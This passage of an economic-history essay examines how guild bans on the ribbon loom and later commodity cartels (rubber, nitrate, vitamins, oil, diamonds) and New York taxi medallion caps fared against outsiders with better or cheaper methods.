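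One of the ringleaders also got a loom owner to sign a bond under which the owner would owe £100 if he ever used "the Engine" again, and the crowd then left. The bond was a capacity limit with a penalty clause, agreed under threat. The pamphlet *A True Narrative of All the Proceed Against the Weavers* reports that it was read out in court as evidence against the ringleader.

The jury convicted all eleven prisoners tried that September. The court fined the three who confessed 20 marks each, about £13. It fined the other eight 500 marks each, about £333, and sentenced them to three days in the pillory. The magistrates had earlier urged the weavers to seek any remedy the law allowed. Unlike the German weavers, who had an emperor to enforce their limit, the London rioters had to enforce theirs against the government.

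### Basel adopts the loom

Emanuel Hoffmann returned to Basel in early 1667 from a long stay with relatives in Amsterdam, bringing a loom he had smuggled out of Haarlem. He also persuaded the city council to permit its use, which mattered as much as the smuggling. Other producers copied him, and by 1670 the city had 22 such looms.

The guild's ribbon weavers complained that year. They feared competition from the merchants who owned the new looms, and also that the Empire would ban Basel ribbons because of the looms. The merchants proposed a new export tax on the looms' output, and the council sided with them. Basel's merchants had more or less outbid the weavers for the council's support, as a much more efficient producer could outbid its partner for a ruler's support in the two-firm example. But their payment went to the city's treasury rather than to the weavers they displaced.

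The merchants supplied looms and silk to village families, who often farmed a little as well. Basel had 222 of the looms by 1690 and 2,206 by 1786. If each wove 16 ribbons at once, each ribbon as fast as an ordinary loom wove one, the looms of 1786 could do the work of about 35,000 ordinary ones.

The number of looms grew by about 12% a year from 1670 to 1690 and by 2.4% a year over the next 96 years. The first imperial decree came near the end of the faster period, so it may have slowed Basel's growth, and the city's trade hardly grew until 1720. But growth of 12% a year from a base of 22 looms could not have lasted long anyway. Burghartz also dates Basel's dominance of the German ribbon market to the 1680s, the same decade as the decree.

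When Charles VI renewed the decree in 1719, Basel's merchants warned that several thousand people would starve. Their envoys achieved little at the imperial court in Vienna. Basel then reached a fairly cheap settlement in Frankfurt that secured its access to the city's trade fair, the most important one for its merchants. The terms suggest that Frankfurt cared more about keeping the business than about enforcing the ban.

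Once the merchants had the loom, they wanted limits of their own. In 1685 other manufacturers accused Franz and Adam Leisler of poaching workers and dumping ribbons at fairs, and tried unsuccessfully to restrain them. In 1718 the council stopped tolerating contractors based in the countryside, which left the business to citizens of Basel. It banned the export of looms from the countryside in 1722, and from 1737 factory workers who took jobs abroad could lose their property.

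People evaded these limits too. In 1731 a former rural contractor, Hans Peter Thommen, left for Potsdam in Prussia with a group of weavers. Others took their skills to Marseille and Nîmes. The Basel authorities jailed Marx von Känel for working for a ribbon firm in another Swiss town, but he escaped. In 1762 the Habsburg ruler Maria Theresa, whose father, Charles VI, had renewed the imperial ban, gave him a privilege to set up a "Swiss ribbon factory" just outside Vienna.

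### From ban to bounty

In July 1749 Frederick II of Prussia allowed his guild ribbon makers to use the looms. He explained in the edict that ordinary looms were slow and needed so many workers that wages used up the profit. Much cheaper Swiss and Dutch ribbons were entering his lands in large quantities. He saw no reason to give up a means of keeping prices low just because other states' laws called it contrary to guild custom. He also ordered the guilds to treat anyone who worked on the looms as a member in good standing, so the guilds continued without the limit on method.

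Saxony went further in March 1765 by lifting its ban and offering weavers 50 rix-dollars for every loom that could make 12 to 15 silk ribbons at once. It noted that other German states had already lifted their bans. A file on the change in the City Archives Dresden is titled *Die Wieder-Einführung der Band- und Schnur-Mühlen* ("The Re-introduction of Ribbon and Cord Mills"), which suggests that Saxons had used ribbon mills before the ban.

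| Territory | Start of the ban or restriction | First known retreat | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | 1623 | Slightly looser rules, 1661 | 38 |
| Prussia, under the imperial decree | 1685 | Looms open to all guild ribbon makers, 1749 | 64 |
| Vienna, under the imperial decree | 1685 | Privilege for one factory, 1762 | 77 |
| Saxony, under its own ban | 1720 | Repeal and bounties, 1765 | 45 |

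Saxony had also been subject to the imperial decree, so its weavers worked under one ban or another for 80 years. Enforcement was patchy, so these figures may overstate how long the bans were effective. A loom from Holland had been running at Charlottenburg, near Berlin, since 1718 or 1728, at the Prussian king's expense.

Bans on the looms also lasted much longer than bans on the ribbons. An inspector could find a machine more than two metres wide in a town workshop, but a finished ribbon fits in a pocket and is hard to trace to the loom that made it. As Frederick's complaint about imports shows, most Prussian weavers already had to compete with the loom but could not use one themselves.

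### Where new methods settled

Other industries besides ribbon-making also grew up outside guild territory. By 1782, Normandy's guild-free enclaves held most of the province's cotton industry and all of its woollen, stocking, paper, glass, metal, chemical and ceramics industries. The English towns that introduced the machines of the Industrial Revolution, among them Manchester, Birmingham, Leeds and Halifax, had no guilds. In the German-speaking lands, English textile machinery arrived first in the politically fragmented Rhineland and in Saxony, whose rulers had been weakening guilds since the sixteenth century. In Austria, Württemberg, Bavaria and Silesia, strong guilds used government protection to keep innovations out until well into the nineteenth century.

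Ogilvie collects these cases to show that guilds held technology back, but two of them complicate that argument. Saxony banned the ribbon loom for 45 years even though its guilds were weak. Three years before that ban ended, the Habsburg court sponsored a ribbon-loom factory in a land where guilds were strong. A ruler could ban a machine without much pressure from guilds, or make an exception to a ban that guilds wanted to keep.

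### Whether guilds also spread techniques

Other historians think guilds did more for technology than this record suggests. Epstein (2006) disputed the view that guilds seeking privileged profits had kept technical change close to zero before about 1800. He opened his paper with a French official's remark from 1762 that crafts never pass from one nation to another in writing, because people can learn them only by watching and practice.

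If skill exists mainly in people, an organisation that trains them and moves them around may help it spread. Epstein and others argue that guild apprenticeships passed techniques from one generation to the next, and that journeymen, who in many trades had to travel, carried them across Europe. Guilds also gathered craftsmen in one place, where they could learn from each other. Their monopoly profits may have encouraged invention by letting an inventor keep some of the gain.

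The history of the engine loom supports half of this argument, since the loom spread because people who knew it moved, as Epstein would expect. But Hoffmann was a merchant visiting relatives, Thommen was a failed contractor whom a Prussian inspector had recruited, and von Känel had trained in a trading firm. None of them was a journeyman on his compulsory travels, and all three took their knowledge elsewhere against the wishes of the authorities in the places that had the loom first.

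Ogilvie makes a similar argument in reply to Epstein. England and the Low Countries did not require journeymen to travel and were among the most inventive places in Europe, while many German and Austrian territories required it and lagged behind. Craftsmen also cluster in economies without guilds. Women and Jews, whom guilds mostly refused to train, learned the techniques anyway, and guild members fought them because customers couldn't tell their work from a master's.

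She accepts that guild masters invented some new techniques and that guilds adopted others. She thinks this was bound to happen when most specialised craftsmen belonged to a guild, so a list of inventions by guild members cannot show whether guilds helped innovation. The relevant test is whether the same trade did better without a guild. Her best example is precision instruments. In eighteenth-century London, the clockmakers' and spectacle-makers' guilds no longer controlled entry or methods, newcomers from neighbouring trades brought in ideas, and the industry became the most advanced in Europe. In France, guild rules on workshop size, staff numbers and output stifled the same industry, and royal protection only partly made up for them.

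The two also disagreed about what a defence of guilds has to prove. Epstein denied having called guilds efficient, saying he had never claimed they were "socially optimal". Ogilvie replies in *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?* that he was confusing efficiency with fairness. She defines an institution as inefficient if, under some workable alternative, the winners would gain more than the losers lost, whether or not the winners compensated them. By this test, a ban on the loom was inefficient if loom owners and ribbon buyers could have compensated the old weavers and still been better off. Basel's merchants paid the city instead, but this does not affect the test.

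Epstein died before he could respond to Ogilvie's rebuttal, according to *the trouble with guilds*, an essay on the exchange. Ogilvie has the stronger case on the narrower question of whether guilds slowed the adoption of machines that replaced their members, and the ribbon bans are strong evidence for it. Her comparisons between regions are less decisive about cause, because places with weak guilds often also had larger markets and more competition, either of which could have both brought in the machines and weakened the guilds.

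### When adopters can afford to win

The economists Desmet and Parente base their explanation on market size. In a VoxEU article, they argue that workers form a guild to block a technology only when switching to it would be profitable for a producer, but the profit would be too small to cover the cost of overcoming the workers' resistance.

In a simplified example, a machine costs 100 coins to install and saves one coin on every piece sold, and overcoming the weavers' resistance costs another 300. If the market takes fewer than 100 pieces, nobody wants the machine, and the weavers have no reason to organise against it. Between 100 and 400 pieces, the savings would cover the machine but not the cost of overcoming resistance, so the weavers form a guild and keep the machine out. Above 400, the savings cover both, and the guild can no longer keep it out. In the full model, a larger market also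 brings stronger competition.

If this is right, guilds should be rare in small and large markets and common in between. Desmet and Parente find this pattern in data on 55 Italian cities from the fourteenth to the nineteenth century, using population as a proxy for market size. (They call the pattern U-shaped, but it is an inverted U.) Paris does not fit the pattern well. It was one of the largest cities in Europe, but Ogilvie counts 124 guilds there in 1700 and 133 in 1766.

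Basel suggests why population can be a misleading measure of market size. The city was small, but its merchants sold across the Empire, and those sales paid for the export tax that helped win over the council. A loom owner who could sell only to the townspeople would have had much less to offer. Market size therefore explains Basel's choice fairly well, provided it means the market a producer can reach. Import bans shrink that market, so they also leave adopters less money for overcoming resistance at home.

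Desmet and Parente present their model as an alternative to the view of Joel Mokyr and other historians that guilds lost power when enlightened thinkers persuaded society that innovation benefits everyone. The Prussian edict gives some support to both explanations. Frederick began with cheap foreign ribbons, which suggests competition, but he also called the refusal to use the looms a harmful guild "abuse", which sounds like the new attitude. Saxony's reason, that other states had already given way, points more towards competition. Elsewhere the state itself paid to fight resistance to new machines, as when the British government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, the textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

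### Whether the ban widened the gap

A ban on a machine also stops people from learning to build, run and improve it. In the two-firm example, the productivity gap has a cause outside the agreement. If the agreement itself discourages members from improving, then the longer it lasts, the further they fall behind whoever stayed out.

Ogilvie describes several ways guild rules had this effect, often unintentionally. Guilds prescribed how to make a product so they could spot unlicensed work, but the prescribed methods also ruled out better ones. They set minimum prices, so a master who found a cheaper method could not win customers by charging less. Masters had also invested years of compulsory training in the old technique, which gave them a reason to defend it. When the woollen weavers' guilds in Brno, in the Habsburg lands, lost their power over entry and technology in the 1760s, the industry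 immediately began to grow rapidly.

Late adopters of the ribbon loom started well behind. Berlin had to hire workers from abroad for its first loom, and Saxony had to pay people to install a machine that Basel's merchants had once eagerly bought with their own money. Thommen had little success in Potsdam. Von Känel's factory near Vienna used Basel's methods and weavers but almost went bankrupt in 1769, partly because Basel ribbons were still cheaper. By then Basel had a century of practice, and its merchants also had capital, cheap rural labour and established buyers. It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap was due to the ban and how much to these other advantages.

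Places that had fallen behind could still catch up. Von Känel's successors made ribbon weaving Vienna's most important trade by the end of the century, with customers in the Balkans and the Levant. France banned cotton printing until 1759. Soon after the ban ended, Christoph-Philipp Oberkampf, who had learned the trade in a family of printers with experience in Basel, founded a works near Versailles that outgrew earlier ones. In both cases, people who knew the method came from places that had never stopped using it.

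Protection did not always make producers stagnate. Basel's silk dyers kept their guild protection, while the ribbon weavers lost theirs. In the early eighteenth century manufacturers complained that the dyers could not produce fashionable colours such as a deep red called ponceau, and sent much of their yarn to Zurich, Bern and Holland. In 1745 the council banned the manufacturers from dyeing for themselves. The dyers then adapted, the city let each master employ many more workers, and the manufacturers got a say in prices. Burghartz knows of no further complaints from the second half of the century. The dyers' limit lasted because the city raised it as the industry grew, and because manufacturers could already have yarn dyed elsewhere if the work was poor.

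Rulers could also protect their weavers' sales without restricting their tools. The title of a 1765 file in the Landesarchiv Sachsen-Anhalt, *Aufhebung des Verbots über Nutzung der Band- und Schnurmühlen*, mentions both the end of a ban on ribbon mills and a new ban on buying foreign goods for use at home. Together, these measures kept foreign competitors out while letting local weavers catch up with them. The earlier bans had kept the loom out of most German workshops for two or three generations, so a weaver could spend a whole career without competing against one in his own town. But they had not kept out Basel's ribbons, and by the time the weavers could use the loom, much of the industry was in Basel.

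## Output quotas against cheaper outside supply

In the 1920s rubber growers in the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, took business from British planters, much as Basel had taken it from German ribbon weavers, but they used the same trees as the British and cheaper labour. The timing of such losses is easier to trace under commodity agreements than under guilds, because governments and producers recorded tonnages and market shares. Outsiders in rubber, nitrate, vitamins, oil and diamonds did not always have lower costs than members, and only some had reason to want a quota.

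### Rubber and the farmers outside the scheme

From November 1922, British Malaya and Ceylon limited their rubber exports under the Stevenson scheme. British territories then produced about 70% of the world's rubber. Officials assessed how much each estate could produce, let it export a percentage of that amount, and charged a prohibitive duty if it exported more. According to an official British study, *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*, the permitted percentage rose when rubber sold in London for more than 1s. 3d., or 15 pence, a pound and fell when it sold for less.

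According to a parliamentary question in Hansard (1926), production costs were originally estimated at about 10 pence a pound, so the scheme aimed at a markup of about 50%. In 1925 the price rose from 1s. 6d. in January to 4s. 8d. in June, more than five times the estimated cost. Part of the rise came from carmakers switching to low-pressure tyres, each of which needed about two more pounds of rubber, but the scheme also kept restricted estates from exporting their full assessed output until February 1926. Levenstein and Suslow report that rubber had the highest markup in Griffin's sample of 54 cartels, at 400%, compared with an average of 45%. By contrast, a coal cartel that operated in north-east England between 1770 and 1845 raised its price by only 6 to 8% when its rules were in force, which did much less to help outsiders grow.

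The Dutch refused to join the Stevenson scheme. British companies, whose estates produced 25 to 30% of the Dutch colony's rubber, voluntarily agreed to limit their exports. The other estates and the local farmers did not. The farmers grew rubber alongside other crops, tapped it with family labour and had few cash costs. In July 1925 the Colonial Secretary, Leo Amery, told Parliament that he understood both the producing area and output in the Dutch colony had increased, "especially from native sources" (Hansard, 1925). In another exchange, recorded in Hansard's *Rubber output restriction*, he conceded that the scheme must benefit producers outside it, but saw no reason to expect long-run harm to British interests.

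The scheme held exports at 60% of each estate's assessed output from May 1927 until it ended in November 1928, while outsiders sold all they could produce. By the end, the British territories' share of world output had fallen from about 70% to a little over half.

The high prices of 1925 did most of their damage later. According to *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*, a rubber tree takes five or six years to give a commercial crop, and its yield rises until the tree is 12 to 14 years old. Trees planted in 1925 therefore gave their first crop in 1930 or 1931, after the scheme had ended and during the Depression. The extra Dutch rubber of the 1920s must have come mostly from trees already in the ground, which farmers often tapped too heavily.

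In 1934 the Dutch did join a successor, the International Rubber Regulation Agreement, along with Britain, France, India and Siam. It gave each territory an export quota and banned most new planting. The Dutch authorities could not negotiate with several hundred thousand farmers, so they first limited the farmers' exports with a special tax and later gave them individual quotas. The agreement lasted until the Japanese invasion of South-East Asia in 1941 and 1942.

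Even this agreement did not protect Malaya's position. *The Evolving Political Economy of Malaya's Rubber Development* notes that restrictions on planting kept Malaya's rubber area almost unchanged, while the Dutch colony expanded so much that by 1941 it produced more than Malaya. The restrictions also slowed technical progress in Malayan rubber growing, just before synthetic rubber became a serious competitor.

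### Nitrate from the air

Chile had almost the only large deposits of sodium nitrate, which farmers used as fertiliser and armies used in explosives. From 1884 its producers formed a series of combinations to limit shipments. The state taxed each ton exported, and in the years before the First World War this tax brought in about half of its revenue. The producers and the state therefore both wanted a high price, which foreign buyers paid.

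In 1913 BASF opened the first plant to use the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air. At the time, Chile supplied roughly 55% of the world's commercial nitrogen. Most of the rest was a by-product of turning coal into coke and gas. Coke makers could not greatly increase their nitrogen output without also selling more coke, a constraint that Haber-Bosch plants did not have. Chile's share had fallen to a little under a quarter by 1929 and was below a tenth for much of the 1930s.

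The war hid the threat at first because armies bought huge amounts of nitrate, which kept Chilean exports high. But the British blockade cut Germany off from Chile, so Germany built ammonia plants without much regard to cost. The plants remained after the war, and other governments then subsidised their own so that they would not depend on imports in the next one. Lower Chilean prices might have slowed this construction but probably wouldn't have stopped it.

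The Chilean producers' association fixed prices and divided sales from 1919 until 1927, when it suspended its price controls as sales fell. Its members also tried to catch up with cheaper outside producers. In 1926 the Guggenheim company opened a works in Chile with a process that could use poorer ore, and in 1931 the state merged most of the industry into one company, which failed within two years. European makers of synthetic nitrogen formed their own cartel in 1930, and Chile took part in it as a minor supplier.

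### A quota on whatever the Chinese left

The vitamin B6 cartel lost market share much faster. Roche and two Japanese companies, Takeda and Daiichi, formed it in January 1991. Chinese producers' share of the world market rose from 3% that year to 48% in 1993, according to Levenstein and Suslow.

The cartel's quotas hid its members' loss of market share. According to the European Commission's decision on the vitamin cartels, published on EUR-Lex, the members divided only the "available" market, meaning world sales minus those of Chinese producers. A member with a third of the available market could have met its quota exactly in both years while its share of the world market fell from 32% to 17%. The citric acid cartel had a similar problem.

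At first the agreement seemed to work well. The European price rose from 51 German marks a kilo in early 1991 to almost 80 a year later, and from July 1992 the members' minimum was 90. But part of this rise was luck, because two other producers, BASF and Merck, had left the market, and Daiichi had closed an old plant seven months before its replacement was due to open.

When Chinese sales grew, the members disagreed about how to respond. Roche wanted to cut sales in line with the shrinking market, while Takeda thought prices could hold even if it sold more. Daiichi avoided joint meetings and sold below the others' prices. Roche and Takeda decided to match Daiichi's prices but not the Chinese ones. In July 1994, after the members had given up, Roche cut its price by 28% to match Chinese prices. Its lowest list price was then 53 marks, about what the vitamin had cost when the cartel began.

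The Chinese suppliers may not have been more efficient than the cartel's members. The Commission notes reports that they sold below production cost, though producers who are losing business often say this about cheaper rivals. If the reports were true, someone was covering the losses, and the cartel would have had to outlast that support. The effect on members was much the same whether the low prices came from greater efficiency or from selling at a loss.

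The folic acid cartel also failed, although it was better organised. Roche had 42% of the available market and three Japanese producers had 58%. They checked sales every quarter and could adjust allocations when a member sold too much. For 1993 they planned to sell 110.6 tonnes in Europe but sold only about 80. They then cut their world quota for 1994 from 320 tonnes to 275 and still fell some 50 tonnes short. In June 1994 Takeda told Roche that the agreement was "no longer in effect". The cartel had a compensation rule, as long-lived cartels tend to, but such a rule moves sales between members and cannot recover sales lost to outsiders.

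The cartel in methionine, an amino acid that farmers add to poultry feed, faced a single large outsider. It began in February 1986, when its members made nearly all the world's supply, and prices rose for three years. Around 1989 one member, Sumitomo, left the cartel, and Monsanto entered the market with its liquid form of methionine. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 2 July 2002* (2003) cites an estimate that prices had fallen by 30% by that autumn.

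The remaining members considered fighting to regain their market share but decided in 1990 to concentrate on raising prices. This left room for the outsider to expand, and the liquid form eventually reached about half of world consumption. Producers argued for years over which form worked better, so it is unclear how large Monsanto's advantage was.

Two cartel members also had a stake in the liquid form. In 1991 Nippon Soda and the trading company Mitsui bought Monsanto's feed additives business and renamed it Novus. Nippon Soda stayed in the cartel while part-owning its main competitor. Rhône-Poulenc made the liquid form at plants in Spain and the United States, although most of its output was still powder. These investments gave both companies some protection if the liquid displaced the powder, and perhaps less reason to defend the old agreement. The cartel continued, at least formally,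 for about ten years after Monsanto's entry.

### How Texas held back its wells

The Texas limits on oil production lasted about forty years, despite competition from much cheaper foreign oil. In October 1930 a driller discovered the huge East Texas field, and by the following summer so many small producers were pumping there that oil sold for around ten cents a barrel. The Texas Railroad Commission, the state agency that regulated oil, set a maximum output for the field. Many producers ignored the limit, so in August 1931 the governor sent in troops to shut the wells.

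Smuggling of "hot oil" across the state line continued until 1935, when Congress banned interstate trade in oil produced above the limit. As with the railroads, only a government whose territory covered the market could enforce the limit. By the 1950s federal enforcement was no longer enough, because wells in the Middle East could produce oil for a small fraction of the cost in Texas. In 1959 the United States capped oil imports at about a tenth of its market. Texas still had to hold back more and more of its own oil, and in the early 1960s the commission let regulated wells run at less than 30% of their assessed rate.

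The rules protected high-cost producers. The state exempted its least productive wells from the cuts, so the best wells stood idle for most of the month while poor ones pumped at full capacity. The state also set limits largely by well, which gave landowners a reason to drill more wells than they needed. A productive owner could do little about this, because the state could prosecute him and the import quota kept foreign competitors out.

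The limit stopped restricting output in 1972 because demand had caught up with what American wells could produce. The commission let the wells run at full capacity, and the United States soon dropped its import quotas. Texas could no longer control the price because it had no spare oil, even though nobody had defected.

### OPEC and its more expensive rivals

OPEC faced the opposite problem in the 1980s, when its Gulf members had the cheapest oil in the world to produce but lost customers to outsiders whose oil was some of the most expensive. Oil prices had risen roughly tenfold during the 1970s, which made it worth drilling in the North Sea. By 1985 Britain and Norway produced about 3.5 million barrels a day, up from almost nothing ten years earlier. High prices also led consumers to use less oil.

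OPEC began setting quotas for its members in 1982, and the members routinely broke them. The political scientist Jeff Colgan calculated that members produced more than their quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. Saudi Arabia made up for much of the excess by cutting its own output from around 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to under 3 million in the summer of 1985. By then OPEC's share of world output had dropped from nearly half to less than a third.

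Saudi Arabia then stopped cutting its output to make up for the others and began to win back customers, and in 1986 the price fell to about 10 dollars a barrel. This carried out the enforcer's threat from the two-firm example, and it hurt the other members badly. But it did little to remove the North Sea producers, who had already paid for their platforms and kept pumping at prices too low to justify building new ones.

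American shale producers were easier to push back. A shale well loses most of its flow within a few years, so output falls quickly when drilling stops. After OPEC refused to cut production in November 2014, the price fell from about $75 a barrel to below $30 in early 2016, and American output dropped by about a tenth. But the producers who survived had learned to drill more cheaply, and by 2019 the United States was producing over 12 million barrels a day, up from 5 million in 2008. The price war probably increased the outsiders' advantage in the long run by forcing them to cut their costs.

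At the end of 2016 OPEC invited some of its competitors in, as the citric acid makers had done with Cerestar. Russia, Kazakhstan and several others joined it to form OPEC+. American shale producers could not join in the same way, because there were hundreds of them and antitrust law forbade them to agree on output. The Texas Railroad Commission still had the power to limit production in Texas, and considered using it when demand collapsed in 2020, but decided against it.

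### Quotas that reward unused capacity

Members who divide a market need a basis for setting quotas. Using capacity seems fair, but a member can then get a larger quota by building more.

Norwegian cement makers sold all their cement through a joint office, set up in 1923, which gave each company a share of the home market equal to its share of total capacity (Röller and Steen, 2005, *On the Workings of a Cartel*). The cartel did not limit capacity, and the companies exported whatever they did not sell at home.

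Suppose two companies split a home market of 100 tons in proportion to their capacity. Each ton costs 6 coins to make and sells for 10 at home or 5 abroad. If each has capacity for 50 tons, each earns 200 coins. Now one doubles its capacity to 100 tons. Its share of the home market rises to two thirds, and although it loses a coin on each of the 33 tons it exports, its profit rises to about 233. Its partner's profit falls to about 117, so the partner expands as well. Once each has capacity for 125 tons, neither gains by building more, but they export 60% of their output at a loss and each earns only 125 coins. Each expansion raised the profit of the company that made it, but together the expansions cut the companies' combined profit by more than a third.

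The Norwegian figures look much like this. Between 1955 and 1968, the country's cement output rose by 150%, while its consumption rose by only 50%. In 1968 it exported almost as much cement as it had produced in 1955, and Röller and Steen estimate that exports sold for less than they cost to produce.

Steen and Sørgard, in *Semicollusion in the Norwegian Cement Market*, concluded that the race for home quotas fits the overbuilding better than other explanations, such as the companies expecting more demand or wanting to deter newcomers. The timing supports this. Norway rationed imports of equipment until the mid-1950s, so the companies needed government permission to expand, and the old quota formula did little harm. The boom in capacity began when rationing ended.

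The three companies merged in 1968, and the new company closed the surplus plant during the 1970s. Röller and Steen calculate that by then the merger was better for the country than the cartel, though open competition would have been better still. They also cite similar races for quota among German cement makers in the 1920s and 1930s. Earlier economists they cite gave the Texas oil industry of the 1930s as another example of producers who could not agree to limit capacity.

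OPEC members may have competed for quotas in a similar way on paper, by overstating their oil reserves. During the 1980s they discussed using reserves as one basis for quotas. Between 1984 and 1990, Kuwait, the UAE, Iran, Iraq, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia together raised their stated reserves by almost 300 billion barrels, without discoveries close to that scale. Some of these revisions may have corrected cautious estimates by the foreign companies that used to run the fields. But outsiders could not check the numbers, and a country that left its own unchanged risked a smaller share.

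OPEC+ tried to solve this problem with an outside audit. In November 2025 its ministers agreed that consultants would assess how much each member could sustainably produce, and that these figures would inform quota baselines from January 2027. The trade journal MEES (2025) expected the change to make the group better at managing the market. Since higher capacity would count towards a larger quota, members had a reason to invest in capacity and to dispute low estimates.

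Iran's baseline would instead come from its average output in August, September and October 2026, according to Argus. That rule rewards high output in those months, which a country at war can hardly achieve.

At the end of November 2026, Iraq rejected the audit's preliminary estimate of its capacity, 4.9 million barrels a day, as too low, and Kazakhstan made the same objection to its own figure (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*). Iraq has warned that it may leave if its quota does not rise. The group postponed the new quotas and plans to set them at its next meeting, in June 2027 or earlier.

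### Who was left in OPEC+ in late 2026

The UAE, the member with the best claim to a larger quota, left five months after ministers approved the audit and eight months before the new baselines were due. It may have expected too little from them or not wanted to wait, and it also had older quarrels with the group. Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd* reports an International Energy Agency forecast that the country will produce more than 5 million barrels a day in 2027. That is nearly 50% more than its last quota allowed.

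The UAE's exit left OPEC with 11 members. It would reduce OPEC's share of world crude output from 35% to 31%, according to US government data in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026). Seven OPEC+ countries now coordinate the voluntary changes in output: Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq, Kuwait, Kazakhstan, Algeria and Oman. ABC News' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026) reports that they have not changed their targets since September. Delegates told Astakhova and colleagues that the targets would stay the same through March 2027.

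These targets are a poor guide to how much the group is holding back, because the war was still keeping most of its Gulf members below them in November, according to EconoTimes' *OPEC+ Keeps December Oil Production Requirements at September 2026 Levels* (2026). A year earlier, OPEC+ had cuts of 3.24 million barrels a day in place, or about 3% of world demand, according to Daily Sabah's *OPEC+ maintains output levels, agrees capacity mechanism*. The real test of the quotas will come when the Gulf can export freely again and the UAE has its new capacity ready.

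### Diamonds from new mines and from factories

De Beers, founded in South Africa in 1888, controlled diamond supply through most of the twentieth century by buying its competitors' stones. Its London office sold the combined supply to selected buyers and kept a stockpile for bad years. In their review, Levenstein and Suslow report that prices nearly doubled after the cartel first formed, and they attribute part of its success to earlier cooperation among miners over property rights and production.

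When geologists found large diamond deposits in Siberia in the 1950s, the Soviet Union agreed to sell most of its exports through De Beers. This suited both sides, since a flood of Soviet stones would have lowered prices for every producer. Zaire stopped selling through De Beers in 1981. De Beers drove down the price of the cheap industrial stones that Zaire mined, and Zaire returned two years later.

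The arrangement became more expensive with each new mine, because De Beers had to buy the extra stones and store those it could not sell at its price. Australia's Argyle mine left the arrangement in 1996, and Canadian mines opened soon afterwards and sold much of their output elsewhere. By 2000, De Beers handled less than two thirds of the world's rough diamonds. That year, after accommodating new mines for about forty years, it announced that it would no longer hold stones back to support the market.

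Laboratory-grown diamonds became a large business only after this limit had ended, so they did not cause its end. They do show how little one mining company can now achieve by restricting its output. In 2018 De Beers began selling laboratory-grown diamonds at 800 dollars a carat, far below what other makers charged, partly to persuade buyers that these were cheap fashion goods rather than substitutes for mined stones. It cut the price of its standard laboratory-grown stones to 500 dollars in 2024 and announced in 2025 that it would close the business. By then wholesale prices for laboratory-grown diamonds had fallen by about 90%.

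De Beers also mined 22% fewer carats in 2024 than the year before, but its prices for comparable rough stones still fell by about a fifth. Weak demand in China caused part of the fall, so laboratory-grown stones do not account for all of it. Some buyers will pay more for a diamond because of where it came from, which gives mined stones some protection. Chilean nitrate had no such protection because wheat responds to nitrogen whether it is mined or synthetic.

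### Outsiders who can join and outsiders who need nobody

The table shows how long each limit lasted after outside producers became a serious threat. Those starting dates are partly a matter of judgement.

| Limit | Outsiders | Their costs compared with members' | Change in market share | Time the limit lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson rubber scheme | Dutch East Indies growers | Lower | British territories fell from about 70% to just over half | 6 years |
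| Chilean nitrate | Synthetic nitrogen makers | Lower in the end | Chile fell from about 55% in 1913 to under 25% in 1929 | About 14 years, including the war |
| Vitamin B6 | Chinese makers | Lower prices, costs unclear | Outsiders rose from 3% to 48% in two years | About 3 years |
| Methionine | Monsanto, later Novus | Unclear | Liquid form rose to about half | About 10 years, with little effect by the end |
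| Texas oil | Foreign producers | Much lower | Import quota held them to about a tenth from 1959 | Over 20 years |
| OPEC in the 1980s | North Sea and others | Higher | OPEC fell from nearly half to under a third | About 4 years before the price collapsed |
| De Beers | New mines | Mixed | De Beers fell from over 80% to under two thirds | About 40 years |

In these seven cases, agreements did not end sooner when outside producers had a larger cost advantage. Foreign oil had the largest advantage, yet the Texas limit lasted more than twenty years after it arrived. OPEC's rivals had higher costs than its members and still broke its price within four years. Texas had an import barrier and De Beers had contracts with most of the new mines, while the B6 makers had neither. Such protections may explain why some agreements lasted longer, but seven well-known cases are not enough to establish this.

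The outsiders who joined produced in particular places, under an authority that could commit them to an agreement. The Soviet state controlled its diamonds, Russia's government could restrain its oil companies, and the Dutch authorities could tax rubber at the port. The outsiders also stood to lose from lower prices, so the members had something to offer them. In rubber, they joined only after twelve years and a depression, when British growers had already suffered most of the damage.

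Synthetic nitrogen can be made without Chilean ore, and diamonds can be made in a laboratory, so a company or government with the method can build a plant almost anywhere without needing anything the old producers control. The old producers can offer to keep the price up, but that mostly helps the newcomer pay for its next plant. An agreement on the newcomers' terms is still possible once they want to restrain one another, as Chile found in 1930.

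The Chinese vitamin C makers were once too numerous for the old cartel to absorb, but they later began to collude themselves. *As China's Trade Clout Grows, So Do Price-Fixing Accusations* (Wilke and Chen, 2006) reports that the four largest made their own agreement in 2001. The price then rose from below 3 dollars a kilo to as much as 9. By 2006, Chinese companies supplied more than 85% of the vitamin C used in the United States.

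## Permits and submission caps when entrants have better technology

In 1937 New York's Board of Aldermen decided that the city had too many taxis for drivers to earn a decent living. It capped permits at 13,595, according to the city's Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020). Owners let about 1,800 of them lapse, so a permit was probably worth very little at first. The number then stayed at 11,787 until 1996. Because the number was fixed and owners could sell their permits, known as medallions, anyone who wanted to start running a taxi had to buy one from an existing owner.

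The price of a permit depends on how much extra income it brings by keeping others out and on how long buyers expect the limit to last. Suppose a taxi medallion brings in $50,000 a year more than the same car and driver could earn without one, buyers want a 5% return, and everyone expects the limit to be permanent. The price is then 50,000 / 0.05, or $1 million. If buyers start to expect a 20% chance each year that the extra income will disappear for good, the price falls to 50,000 / (0.05 + 0.20), or $200,000, even if owners are still earning as much as before.

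| Date | Typical price of a New York medallion |
|---|---|
| Just after the Second World War | $2,500 |
| 1985 | $100,000 |
| March 2014 | $1,164,378 |
| January 2018 | $188,796 |
| May 2021 | $79,106 |
| October 2026 | About $100,000 |

The first four prices come from the Task Force. The fifth, from the middle of the pandemic, comes from Daus's *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*. The last comes from Nessen and Khalifeh's *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (2026). The 2014 price is an average for medallions that the city auctioned in pairs. A month earlier, individual buyers had paid an average of $863,742 at an auction.

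### Entry as a black car

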